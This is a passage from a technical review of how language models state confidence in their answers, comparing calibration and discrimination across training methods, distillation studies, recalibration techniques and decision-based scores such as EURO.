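The researchers also tested the models on MedQA's medical exam questions. They used half of the questions to choose a confidence threshold for 75% accuracy, then applied it to the other half. There, the accepted answers were 78.9% correct for RLSR and 72.2% for RLCR. But the thresholds accepted only 3% of RLSR's answers and 1.4% of RLCR's, or about 30 right out of 38 and 13 out of 18, which is too few to tell which method is better. RLVR couldn't reach the target at any threshold, and rescaling its confidence didn't help because the answers stayed in the same order.

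RLSR's high ECE matters less if someone has a set of answers marked right or wrong. They can use it to recalibrate RLSR's stated confidence, but recalibration can't improve how well RLCR ranks right answers above wrong ones.

### Training a model to state how much its samples agree

Agreement among repeated samples often separates right from wrong answers better than stated confidence does, but it requires several runs for every question. Distillation moves the repeated sampling into training. Researchers sample many answers to each training question, compute how often each answer recurs, and fine-tune the model to state a corresponding confidence after a single answer.

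In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 answers to each of 20,000 questions and calculated each distinct answer's share of the 100. A model can repeat a mistake consistently, so they fitted an increasing function from that share to the observed chance of being right. They divided these probabilities into five equal-width levels, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", and fine-tuned the model to write its answer followed by its level. The training data can also include a chosen number of wrong answers, which may help the model learn when to state low confidence but can also make its answers worse. SaySelf, by contrast, used raw shares and trained only on right answers at this stage.

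The gains in discrimination were largest for Llama 3.2 3B. On SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations, its AUROC was 0.545 when the researchers just asked it for a confidence and 0.784 after distillation. Its RES was at most 0.019 before and at least 0.050 after. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, AUROC rose from 0.548 to 0.743, but accuracy fell from 61.3% to 53.2%. For Ministral-8B, AUROC rose by about 0.1 on both datasets, to 0.693 on MMLU and 0.632 on SocialIQA.

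Hager and colleagues compare methods by AUROC and accuracy rather than ECE, but their results for the highest confidence level give some idea of calibration. Answers at that level, which should cover probabilities from 80% to 100%, were right 76% to 83% of the time across the two models and datasets. The models were therefore slightly overconfident at that level on MMLU and roughly calibrated on SocialIQA.

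Distilled confidence also had a higher AUROC than a method that groups 20 samples by meaning at test time, in all four pairings of model and dataset. That is surprising if distillation only copies the agreement among samples. The model may have learned which kinds of question it tends to get wrong in these datasets, and 20 sampled answers to one question can't show that.

#### A planned failure and an unplanned success

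Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, registered a plan for a similar experiment on Google's Gemma 3 4B before taking any measurements. The model stated near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its answers to TriviaQA questions but got only 57.2% right, and its AUROC was 0.554. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 other TriviaQA questions and set a target confidence for each question based on how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

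Under the plan, training used only questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn false answers. This excluded 893 of the 2,000 questions, including nearly all those with low confidence targets. After training on the rest, the model stated near-maximum confidence slightly more often, its AUROC fell to 0.509, and its accuracy fell to 49.6%. These results met the criteria for stopping that had been fixed in advance.

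Cacioli then ran an experiment that wasn't in the plan, with all 2,000 questions and the same settings. This time AUROC rose to 0.774. The model had learned to state almost only two values:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 494 | 22.3% |
| 95% | 498 | 77.1% |

These counts give an ECE of about 0.18, a REL of 0.031 and a RES of 0.075, which is 30% of the maximum. The untrained model's ECE must have been around 0.4, and its RES was at most 0.026, so both components improved. Relabelling the two values as 22% and 77% would remove the remaining REL. The two values probably reflect the training targets, because the model had got all or none of its ten samples right on 85% of the training questions.

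A control run used the same questions, answers and settings but shuffled the confidence targets among the questions. The model memorised these targets about as well as the real ones, but its AUROC on new questions was 0.501, about chance. The improvement therefore required training on the correct pairing of questions and targets, and isn't explained by learning the format or learning to use low numbers as often as high ones.

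Cacioli stresses that the success needs replication because it came from a change made after seeing a failure. Accuracy also fell by 7.5 points, so the AUROCs before and after cover different sets of errors. Within groups of questions of similar difficulty, training didn't reliably improve the ranking, so the model may mainly have learned which questions are hard for it. A probe on the untrained model's internal state had an AUROC of 0.805, still higher than that of the trained model's stated confidence.

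Cacioli puts the loss from distillation at 22.5%, comparing 0.774 with an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten samples. That comparison seems unfair to the trained model, because the 0.999 comes from counting how many samples were right, which requires the answer key, while ordinary agreement counts only how many samples match. The more useful lesson is that the training data must include answers that deserve low confidence. CalibSFT, the preparatory stage in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, balances its targets for a similar reason.

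#### Which step improves which component

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained two larger models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, to state confidence based on how often sampled answers agree. They sampled ten answers to each question and used the most common one as the target answer. For the target confidence, they used the accuracy they had observed for answers with the same share of the samples. They also trained versions of GPT-4.1-mini on the raw shares. The table gives GPT-4.1-mini's results on new questions from each training dataset.

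| Test set | AUROC: untrained | Raw shares | Corrected shares | ECE: untrained | Raw shares | Corrected shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| GSM8K | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

Learning the raw shares produced all of the gain in discrimination and about half of the gain in calibration. Correcting the shares lowered ECE by a further 0.27 on average and left AUROC the same within the margin of error, as expected from Murphy's identity when a correction mostly preserves order. Accuracy barely changed, so the gain in AUROC can't come from a different set of errors.

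The untrained model's ECE of 0.75 on GSM8K is surprisingly high for grade-school maths. An overconfident model with that ECE can have answered at most a quarter of the questions correctly, so GPT-4.1-mini presumably answered without working through the problems. The results may not hold for models that reason at length before answering.

Training on all three datasets together also helped on new subjects, but less. AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.73 on TruthfulQA, from 0.71 to 0.75 on the medical dataset MetaMedQA, and from 0.58 to 0.63 on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks. ECE fell from 0.23 to 0.18 on MetaMedQA and from 0.33 to 0.20 on LegalBench, but rose from 0.10 to 0.18 on TruthfulQA. Discrimination carried over more evenly than calibration, much as it had with Rewarding Doubt. Llama 3.1 70B showed broadly similar trends.

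Steyvers and colleagues also trained models directly on ranking, by having them choose which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. GPT-4.1-mini got better at this task, but its stated confidence in single answers didn't improve. AUROC on the three new subjects fell by 0.02, which could be chance. Training on both tasks together worked better than training on stated confidence alone, adding 0.03 to AUROC and taking 0.04 off ECE on those subjects. A model can apparently learn to rank questions without getting better at stating its confidence if it isn't trained on both tasks.

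### Adding confidence in the reasoning

*RL-ARC* extends RLCR by asking the model for a second number, its confidence that its reasoning is sound. Let cₐ be its confidence in the answer, cᵣ its confidence in the reasoning and y the outcome. The reward is RLCR's, y − (y − cₐ)², minus a further penalty:

- λ₁(cₐ − cᵣ)² if the answer is right
- λ₂cᵣ² if it is wrong

The two numbers should match for a right answer, and confidence in the reasoning should be low for a wrong one. The penalty is meant to discourage high confidence in answers that rest on faulty reasoning.

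The combined reward is no longer a proper scoring rule for the answer. If both weights are 1 and the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states p / (1 + p(1 − p)), which is about 48% when p is 60% and 83% when p is 90%. These stated values keep the answers in the same order but are lower than the true probabilities. For models that are otherwise overconfident, lowering stated confidence in this way could improve calibration without improving their judgement of the reasoning.

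The results fit that explanation fairly well. All three models were trained on Big-Math. Each figure below is an average over six datasets, with RLCR's result before the arrow and RL-ARC's after it.

| Model | Test sets | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths | 0.58 → 0.60 | 0.22 → 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Other | 0.54 → 0.54 | 0.20 → 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | Maths | 0.76 → 0.83 | 0.16 → 0.15 |
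| Qwen3-8B | Other | 0.66 → 0.69 | 0.22 → 0.17 |
| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Maths | 0.80 → 0.81 | 0.29 → 0.25 |
| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Other | 0.64 → 0.64 | 0.28 → 0.19 |

ECE fell in every row, while AUROC rose by more than 0.03 only for Qwen3-8B on mathematics. That gain is large enough to be interesting, but three of the six mathematics sets are competition exams with a few dozen problems each, and they count as much as the larger sets. RL-ARC also answered more questions correctly than RLCR, by up to 4.6 points for Llama on mathematics.

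On mathematics, a separate predictor of correctness, trained on RLVR's answers, had an AUROC of 0.72 for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.60 for RL-ARC. For Qwen3-8B, both had an AUROC of 0.83. Outside mathematics, the predictor's AUROCs were only 0.51 and 0.57, so stated confidence again carried over better to new kinds of question.

### Low calibration error and poor discrimination on medical images

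Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, trained two models that answer multiple-choice questions about medical images. They showed each question in four versions, pairing the real image or a black one with the original or altered answer options, and measured the model's success rate on each version over ten attempts. A Brier loss moves stated confidence towards that success rate. A second term makes the difference in confidence between versions follow the difference in accuracy, so that confidence drops when a black image replaces one the model needs. A third pulls confidence towards 50%, and a fourth keeps the answers close to the original model's.

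They compared their method with ConfTuner and with SteerConf, which prompts a model for several levels of caution and combines the results. These are the figures for Google's MedGemma-4B on an easier test, OmniMedVQA, and a harder one, MedXpertQA:

| Test | Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | SteerConf | 69.6% | 0.050 | 0.196 | 0.693 |
| OmniMedVQA | ConfTuner | 69.3% | 0.074 | 0.194 | 0.708 |
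| OmniMedVQA | Senoglu and colleagues | 80.5% | 0.184 | 0.111 | 0.926 |
| MedXpertQA | SteerConf | 23.8% | 0.487 | 0.448 | 0.501 |
| MedXpertQA | ConfTuner | 21.8% | 0.561 | 0.494 | 0.507 |
| MedXpertQA | Senoglu and colleagues | 23.4% | 0.184 | 0.257 | 0.514 |

On OmniMedVQA, SteerConf had the lowest ECE because it pulled its confidence towards the average accuracy, much as Model A does. Its RES was at most 0.066, or 31% of its maximum. The new method's RES was at least 0.080, more than half of its maximum, although its ECE was over three times SteerConf's. The pattern was the same for the second model, Qwen2-VL-7B, where the AUROC was 0.884 with the new method and 0.705 with SteerConf.

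Senoglu and colleagues call this a trade-off between calibration and discrimination. Model B has both, so the trade-off is not mathematically necessary. The poor calibration here may come largely from the loss. One of their two configurations gives the Brier term a weight of 0.7 and the pull towards 50% a weight of 0.3. The weighted sum of these terms is lowest when the model states 0.7p + 0.15, where p is the probability that the answer is right, so an answer that is certain to be right should get 85% and one that is certain to be wrong should get 15%. This keeps the ranking but makes the stated confidence too moderate, an error that recalibration could remove. The researchers also chose their settings by AUROC among the most accurate runs, which favours discrimination over calibration.

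Some of the gain in AUROC may come from changes in the model's answers. Training on OmniMedVQA questions raised MedGemma's accuracy on them by 10 points, so the new method had fewer and possibly different errors to detect. Accuracy rose by less than one point on PMC-VQA, a test outside the training data, while AUROC was 0.640, compared with 0.533 for the untrained model.

No method separated right answers from wrong ones on MedXpertQA with either model. The new method still cut MedGemma's ECE from 0.656 to 0.184, entirely by lowering confidence that had been far too high. MedGemma's resulting Brier score of 0.257 is worse than the 0.179 it would have got by stating 23.4% every time. Senoglu and colleagues conclude that accuracy near 20% leaves too little signal for any method based on stated confidence. Low accuracy alone doesn't explain the failure, since RLCR did better than chance on SimpleQA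 with even fewer right answers. But 20% is also the accuracy expected from guessing on questions with five options, and a model that is guessing has no basis for giving its correct guesses higher confidence.

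## What each component is worth when someone uses the confidence

Stated confidence is useful only if it changes what someone does with an answer. A person deciding whether to trust each answer needs both calibration and discrimination, but one is enough for some other uses.

### Accepting or declining an answer

Suppose a user gains 1 point for accepting a right answer, loses 3 for accepting a wrong one, and gets 0 for declining. If an answer has probability p of being right, accepting it yields p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 points on average. That is positive when p is above 75%, so the user should accept those answers and decline the rest.

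Suppose the user gains 1 point for accepting a right answer and loses 3 for accepting a wrong one, so they accept only answers marked above 75%. Model A states 60% for everything, so the user accepts nothing and scores 0. With Model B, the user accepts the 500 answers marked 90%, of which 450 are right and 50 wrong, and scores 450 − 150 = 300. Model C marks its answers 99% or 80%, so the user accepts all 1,000, of which 600 are right and 400 wrong, and scores 600 − 1,200 = −600. Recalibrating C gives it B's labels and raises the score to 300. In this example, calibration prevents the loss, but the user gains points only when the model also separates right answers from wrong ones.

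More generally, if a wrong answer loses L points, the threshold is t = L/(1 + L). Accepting a group of answers with accuracy aₖ is then worth (aₖ − t)/(1 − t) points per answer. Miscalibration loses the user points only when a group's stated confidence is on one side of the threshold and its accuracy is on the other. Discrimination helps only when it puts groups on different sides of the threshold. The table applies this to three thresholds and adds two other uses of confidence.

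| Use | A | B | C | C recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points if a wrong answer costs 1 (threshold 50%) | 200 | 400 | 200 | 400 |
| Points if a wrong answer costs 3 (threshold 75%) | 0 | 300 | −600 | 300 |
| Points if a wrong answer costs 19 (threshold 95%) | 0 | 0 | −500 | 0 |
| Errors found by checking the 500 least confident answers | about 200 | 350 | 350 | 350 |
| Errors expected from the stated confidence (actual: 400) | 400 | 400 | 105 | 400 |

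At the 95% threshold, B's discrimination is worth nothing because only 90% of the answers in its best group are right. The calibrated model from the earlier example, with its 200 flawless answers, would earn 200 points at this threshold despite its lower resolution.

An editor who has time to check half the answers needs the stated confidence only to rank them by how likely they are to be correct, so C is as useful as B. For a manager who wants to know how many errors to expect, A is as useful as B, because that estimate requires only calibration.

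### What it costs to avoid errors by declining

Yona, Geva and Matias argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) that poor discrimination is why factual errors persist even in models with well-calibrated confidence signals. A model can avoid errors by declining to answer when it is unsure, but if its confidence ranks answers poorly, it also withholds many right ones. They found that published AUROCs for factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, cutting errors from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers at an AUROC of 0.71 and about 28% at 0.85. The loss fell below 5% only at 0.95 or above.

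The simulation had 25,000 invented answers, a quarter of them wrong. The researchers drew confidence scores for right answers from a Beta(1.8, 1) distribution, which leans towards high values, and scores for wrong answers from a Beta(1, 1.3), which leans towards low values. They chose these shapes to resemble confidence profiles from an earlier study. They then recalibrated the scores almost perfectly, so the loss comes from the overlap between the two distributions, not from miscalibration.

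The 5% in this result is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. The model gives right answers to about 36% of questions and wrong ones to 5%, so about one in eight of the answers it gives is still wrong. A user might reasonably want at most 5% of the accepted answers to be wrong, and that costs far more. If the user accepts scores above x, the accepted shares are

right: 0.75 × (1 − x^1.8)

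wrong: 0.25 × (1 − x)^1.3

Meeting the stricter target requires x to be about 0.985, which discards about 97% of the right answers.

That figure depends heavily on the shapes assumed at the very top of the scale, and some real systems do much better there. *Zuse* (Imam, 2026) describes three models that choose among given options and return a probability for each instead of writing text. The largest was right 87.5% of the time on a set of European-language tasks, and a user could have accepted 77% of its decisions with at most 5% of them wrong. Imam chose the threshold on the same data, so 77% is an upper limit. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of similar models, reports that one called Jev made only 6 errors in the 819 Portuguese answers to which it gave at least 97% confidence. Choosing among options is easier to automate than recalling obscure facts, so these results don't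 refute the simulation, but they do show that the loss it found doesn't occur in every system.

AUROC alone also doesn't determine how many right answers a user must discard to reduce errors. Model B has an AUROC of 0.8125, and accepting only the answers it gives with 90% confidence cuts errors from 40% to 5% of all questions while discarding 25% of the right answers. The simulation had a higher AUROC, 0.85, but cut errors by less and discarded slightly more of the right answers. Yona and colleagues therefore recommend plotting how many right answers remain at every error rate, instead of reporting only ECE or AUROC.

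The 0.70 to 0.85 range is also becoming dated. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90 on trivia and Jeopardy questions for a signal based on how likely a model is to generate the same answer again. Rewarding Doubt reached 0.86 to 0.91 on the kind of trivia it trained on. These are still below the 0.95 at which the loss nearly disappears.

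#### Checking instead of declining

Yona and colleagues propose that models give doubtful answers with suitable hedging. If each answer in a group is 60% likely to be right, withholding the group loses all the right ones, while hedging lets the user decide what to do with the answers. The hedging should match how consistently the model would repeat an answer, so it doesn't warn users about mistakes the model makes consistently. Yona and colleagues accept these as honest mistakes.

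Adding a third option can also make miscalibration less harmful. Suppose the user in the first example can check any answer for 0.4 points and then use it only if it is right. Checking is worth p − 0.4, so the best policy is to accept above about 87%, check between 40% and 87%, and decline below 40%. Model A now yields 200 points, because the user checks everything. Model B still yields 300. Model C yields 250, because the user accepts the answers marked 99% and checks those marked 80%. C's overconfidence loses the user 50 points here, compared with 900 when the user could only accept or decline.

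### How cheap recalibration is

If a simple correction turns C into B, developers might reasonably concentrate on discrimination and leave calibration to users. The simplest common correction, temperature scaling, has one parameter, T. It raises the odds of the stated confidence c to the power 1/T:

c′/(1 − c′) = (c/(1 − c))^(1/T)

With T = 2, a confidence of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. Values of T above 1 move confidence towards 50%, and values below 1 move it away. To fit T, someone marks a set of answers right or wrong and chooses the value that gives the best logarithmic score.

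Temperature scaling has only one parameter, which isn't enough to calibrate Model C. It never moves a value across 50%, so it can't turn C's 80% into the correct 30%. The best fit is T ≈ 3.2, which gives 81% and 61% and lowers REL from 0.129 to 0.051. At the 75% threshold, this restores the full 300 points because both groups are on the correct side of it. At the 50% threshold, the user would still accept everything and get 200 points instead of 400.

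Platt scaling adds a second parameter, which shifts all the values up or down:

ln(c′/(1 − c′)) = a × ln(c/(1 − c)) + b

Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds of a stated confidence by a and then adds b. With a = 0.95 and b = −2.16, it turns 99% into 90% and 80% into 30%. The added parameter b also matters in practice. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), temperature scaling, which has no b, sometimes raised expected calibration error (ECE) by as much as 0.18.

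The biology benchmark in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* supports the claim that recalibration is easy. Models read a series of experimental results and state the probability that a hypothesis is true. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranked hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.752 and 0.737, but their Brier scores were no better than stating 50% every time. Platt scaling brought calibration close to that of a model trained with a Brier reward. The scaling did not change discrimination, whereas the best version produced by training had an AUROC of 0.820.

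Recalibration helps little when the confidence contains almost no information. In one experiment in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026), Platt scaling moved all the confidence values to between 56% and 61%. ECE was an excellent 0.021, but AUROC was 0.481, slightly below chance. The result is close to Model A, and a user who accepts only answers with at least 75% confidence would reject all of them.

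### Recalibration on new kinds of question

Any such fit needs answers that someone has already marked, from the same kind of question. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) had language models judge other models' answers on eight kinds of task, from mathematics to summarisation, and state the probability that each answer was right. To test what happens when the kinds differ, they fitted corrections on one kind of task and applied them to another.

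By their measure, Platt scaling fitted on the old task did harm in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for a temperature fitted on 16 marked answers from the new task. The comparison isn't quite even, because the methods differ and Platt scaling can more easily overfit the 24 answers it was fitted on. The result still supports both sides of the argument, since recalibration took very few labels but often did harm when those labels came from the old task.

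Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration on a new task from its unmarked answers alone. If two new tasks produce identical-looking questions and confidences, but accuracy is 80% on one and 30% on the other, any correction will treat them the same and must be wrong by at least 25 points on one of them. The change in accuracy doesn't reliably predict how badly a correction carries over either. The correlation between the two was only 0.25, with a margin of error that included zero.

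Zuse's results show why a single correction can fail even within one product. Imam fitted one temperature for the largest model, which reduced calibration error on 7 of 11 data sources. Separate temperatures for each source would have ranged from about 0.25 to 2.5, moving confidence towards 50% for some sources and away from it for others. The model was overconfident on general knowledge and underconfident on grammar. Pooling the sources partly cancelled these errors, giving an ECE of 0.016, compared with an average of 0.035 within sources. Changing the language of the same tasks made no detectable difference. These are a developer's results from single training runs, but the audit in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* found a similar pattern. One model's ECE in Portuguese was 0.045 overall and 0.312 on requests about dates and times, though small groups inflate ECE.

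A user could skip recalibration and use a threshold that gave few enough errors in the past. This is recalibration at a single point, and it has the same weakness. When Imam chose a threshold for 5% errors on one half of an English test and applied it to the other half, 8.9% of the accepted answers were wrong. With the halves swapped, 2.4% were wrong, so the user would have declined more answers than necessary. The model was less accurate on the half with 8.9% errors (83% against 86%), which probably explains part of the difference.

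There is also evidence that calibration can carry over to a new field better than discrimination. When the biology researchers trained a model on two fields and tested it on the third, it kept its calibration but lost much of its ability to rank hypotheses. However, they had set up each field so that exactly half its hypotheses were true. Calibration is much easier to keep when the base rate doesn't change, and the base rate may be different in a user's new questions.

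A company that asks one kind of question thousands of times can easily recalibrate the model's confidence by marking a few dozen answers as right or wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction and then about a tax rule has no such set of marked answers, so they depend on the model's own calibration.

#### When the model changes

A record of past results can also go out of date when the model changes. If an update raises accuracy from 50% to 70%, a constant confidence of 60% is 10 points too high before the update and 10 points too low after it, even though it looks perfectly calibrated when equal numbers of answers from before and after are combined.

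Wang and colleagues trained small add-ons to state confidence, using early versions of three open models saved during initial training, then attached the add-ons to later versions. On TriviaQA, the transferred add-ons had an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.88, compared with 0.89 to 0.90 for add-ons trained on the later versions themselves.

Much of this apparent success came from questions that are easy or hard for every version. Reusing an early version's confidence for the later versions, without looking at their answers, gave an AUROC of about 0.83. The researchers therefore ran a second test using only questions that one version answered correctly and another got wrong. Copied confidence must score 0.5 on these questions, because it is the same for the right and wrong answers. The early add-ons scored between 0.69 and 0.81, and those trained on the later versions scored between 0.80 and 0.84.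 For the largest model, the early add-on scored 0.69, below the 0.71 from assuming that the later version was right.

Training add-ons on several versions at once generally helped. The main losses are in ranking, though, so fitting a new temperature after every update would not recover them. Confidence that looked reliable across all questions may be a poor guide to whether an update has fixed a particular weakness.

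### EURO, a score based on decisions

Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, propose scoring confidence by the decisions it leads to. In their example, a model states 75% on every right answer and 25% on every wrong one. A 50% threshold then gives perfect decisions, yet the model's ECE is 0.25, worse than that of a constant confidence like Model A's.

Their measure, expected utility renormalized by the oracle (EURO), compares the user's result with the best and worst possible ones. For a threshold t, which the user sets from the costs, it is

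EURO(t) = [(1 − t) × right accepted + t × wrong declined] / [(1 − t) × all right + t × all wrong]

EURO is 1 if the user accepts every right answer and declines every wrong one, and 0 if the user does the reverse. In the first example, these two cases score 600 and −1,200 points. Model A scores 0 points, which is two thirds of the way from −1,200 to 600, so its EURO is 0.67. Model B's is 0.83 and Model C's is 0.33, and recalibrating C raises it to 0.83. EURO therefore penalises poor calibration and poor discrimination to the extent that each leads to worse decisions at that threshold.

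Subramani and colleagues also summarise EURO in one number by averaging it over all thresholds from 0 to 1. This average is very close to the Brier score. At threshold t, declining a right answer loses 1 − t and accepting a wrong one loses t. For a right answer with confidence c, the average loss over all thresholds is (1 − c)²/2, and for a wrong one it is c²/2. The Brier score is therefore exactly twice the average loss when every threshold counts equally.

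| Model | EURO at 75% | EURO averaged over thresholds | 1 − Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 0.755 | 0.760 |
| B | 0.83 | 0.849 | 0.850 |
| C | 0.33 | 0.712 | 0.721 |

At 50% accuracy, averaged EURO equals 1 minus the Brier score. At other accuracies the two differ slightly because EURO divides by the best possible result at each threshold before averaging. EURO adds the most information beyond the Brier score when the user knows the stakes and reports it at one threshold or over a narrow range.

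Subramani and colleagues report results for three ranges of stakes, showing how the value of calibration and discrimination changes between them. They tested Qwen3-30B on APIGen, a set of tasks that require a model to write correct calls to software tools. They compared the model's raw token probability, the same probability after Platt scaling, and a predictor trained on the model's internal state. They measured calibration error with a smoothed version of expected calibration error (ECE).

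| Confidence | Calibration error | EURO, thresholds below 33% | 33–67% | Above 67% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.261 | 0.465 | 0.471 | 0.594 |
| After Platt scaling | 0.025 | 0.938 | 0.753 | 0.669 |
| Internal predictor | 0.063 | 0.943 | 0.851 | 0.822 |

At low thresholds, Platt scaling alone achieved almost all of the improvement. The right policy there was to accept nearly every answer, but the raw probabilities were too low to allow it. At high thresholds, Platt scaling achieved only a third of the improvement, because the user has to pick out the answers that are reliable enough. The internal predictor did much better, despite its worse calibration error. These results are for token probabilities, so the proportions may differ for stated confidence.

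Marked answers can also improve discrimination if the user has access to the model's internal state. On the same tasks with Google's Gemma 3 12B, most versions of the internal predictor trained on 25 marked examples did better than two standard recalibration methods given 1,000.

A high EURO doesn't necessarily mean the confidence is useful. On a summarisation task, every method tested with Qwen3-30B, including the raw token probability, scored 0.94 at high thresholds. Only about 22% of the summaries counted as correct, and at that accuracy a user who declined everything would also score about 0.94.
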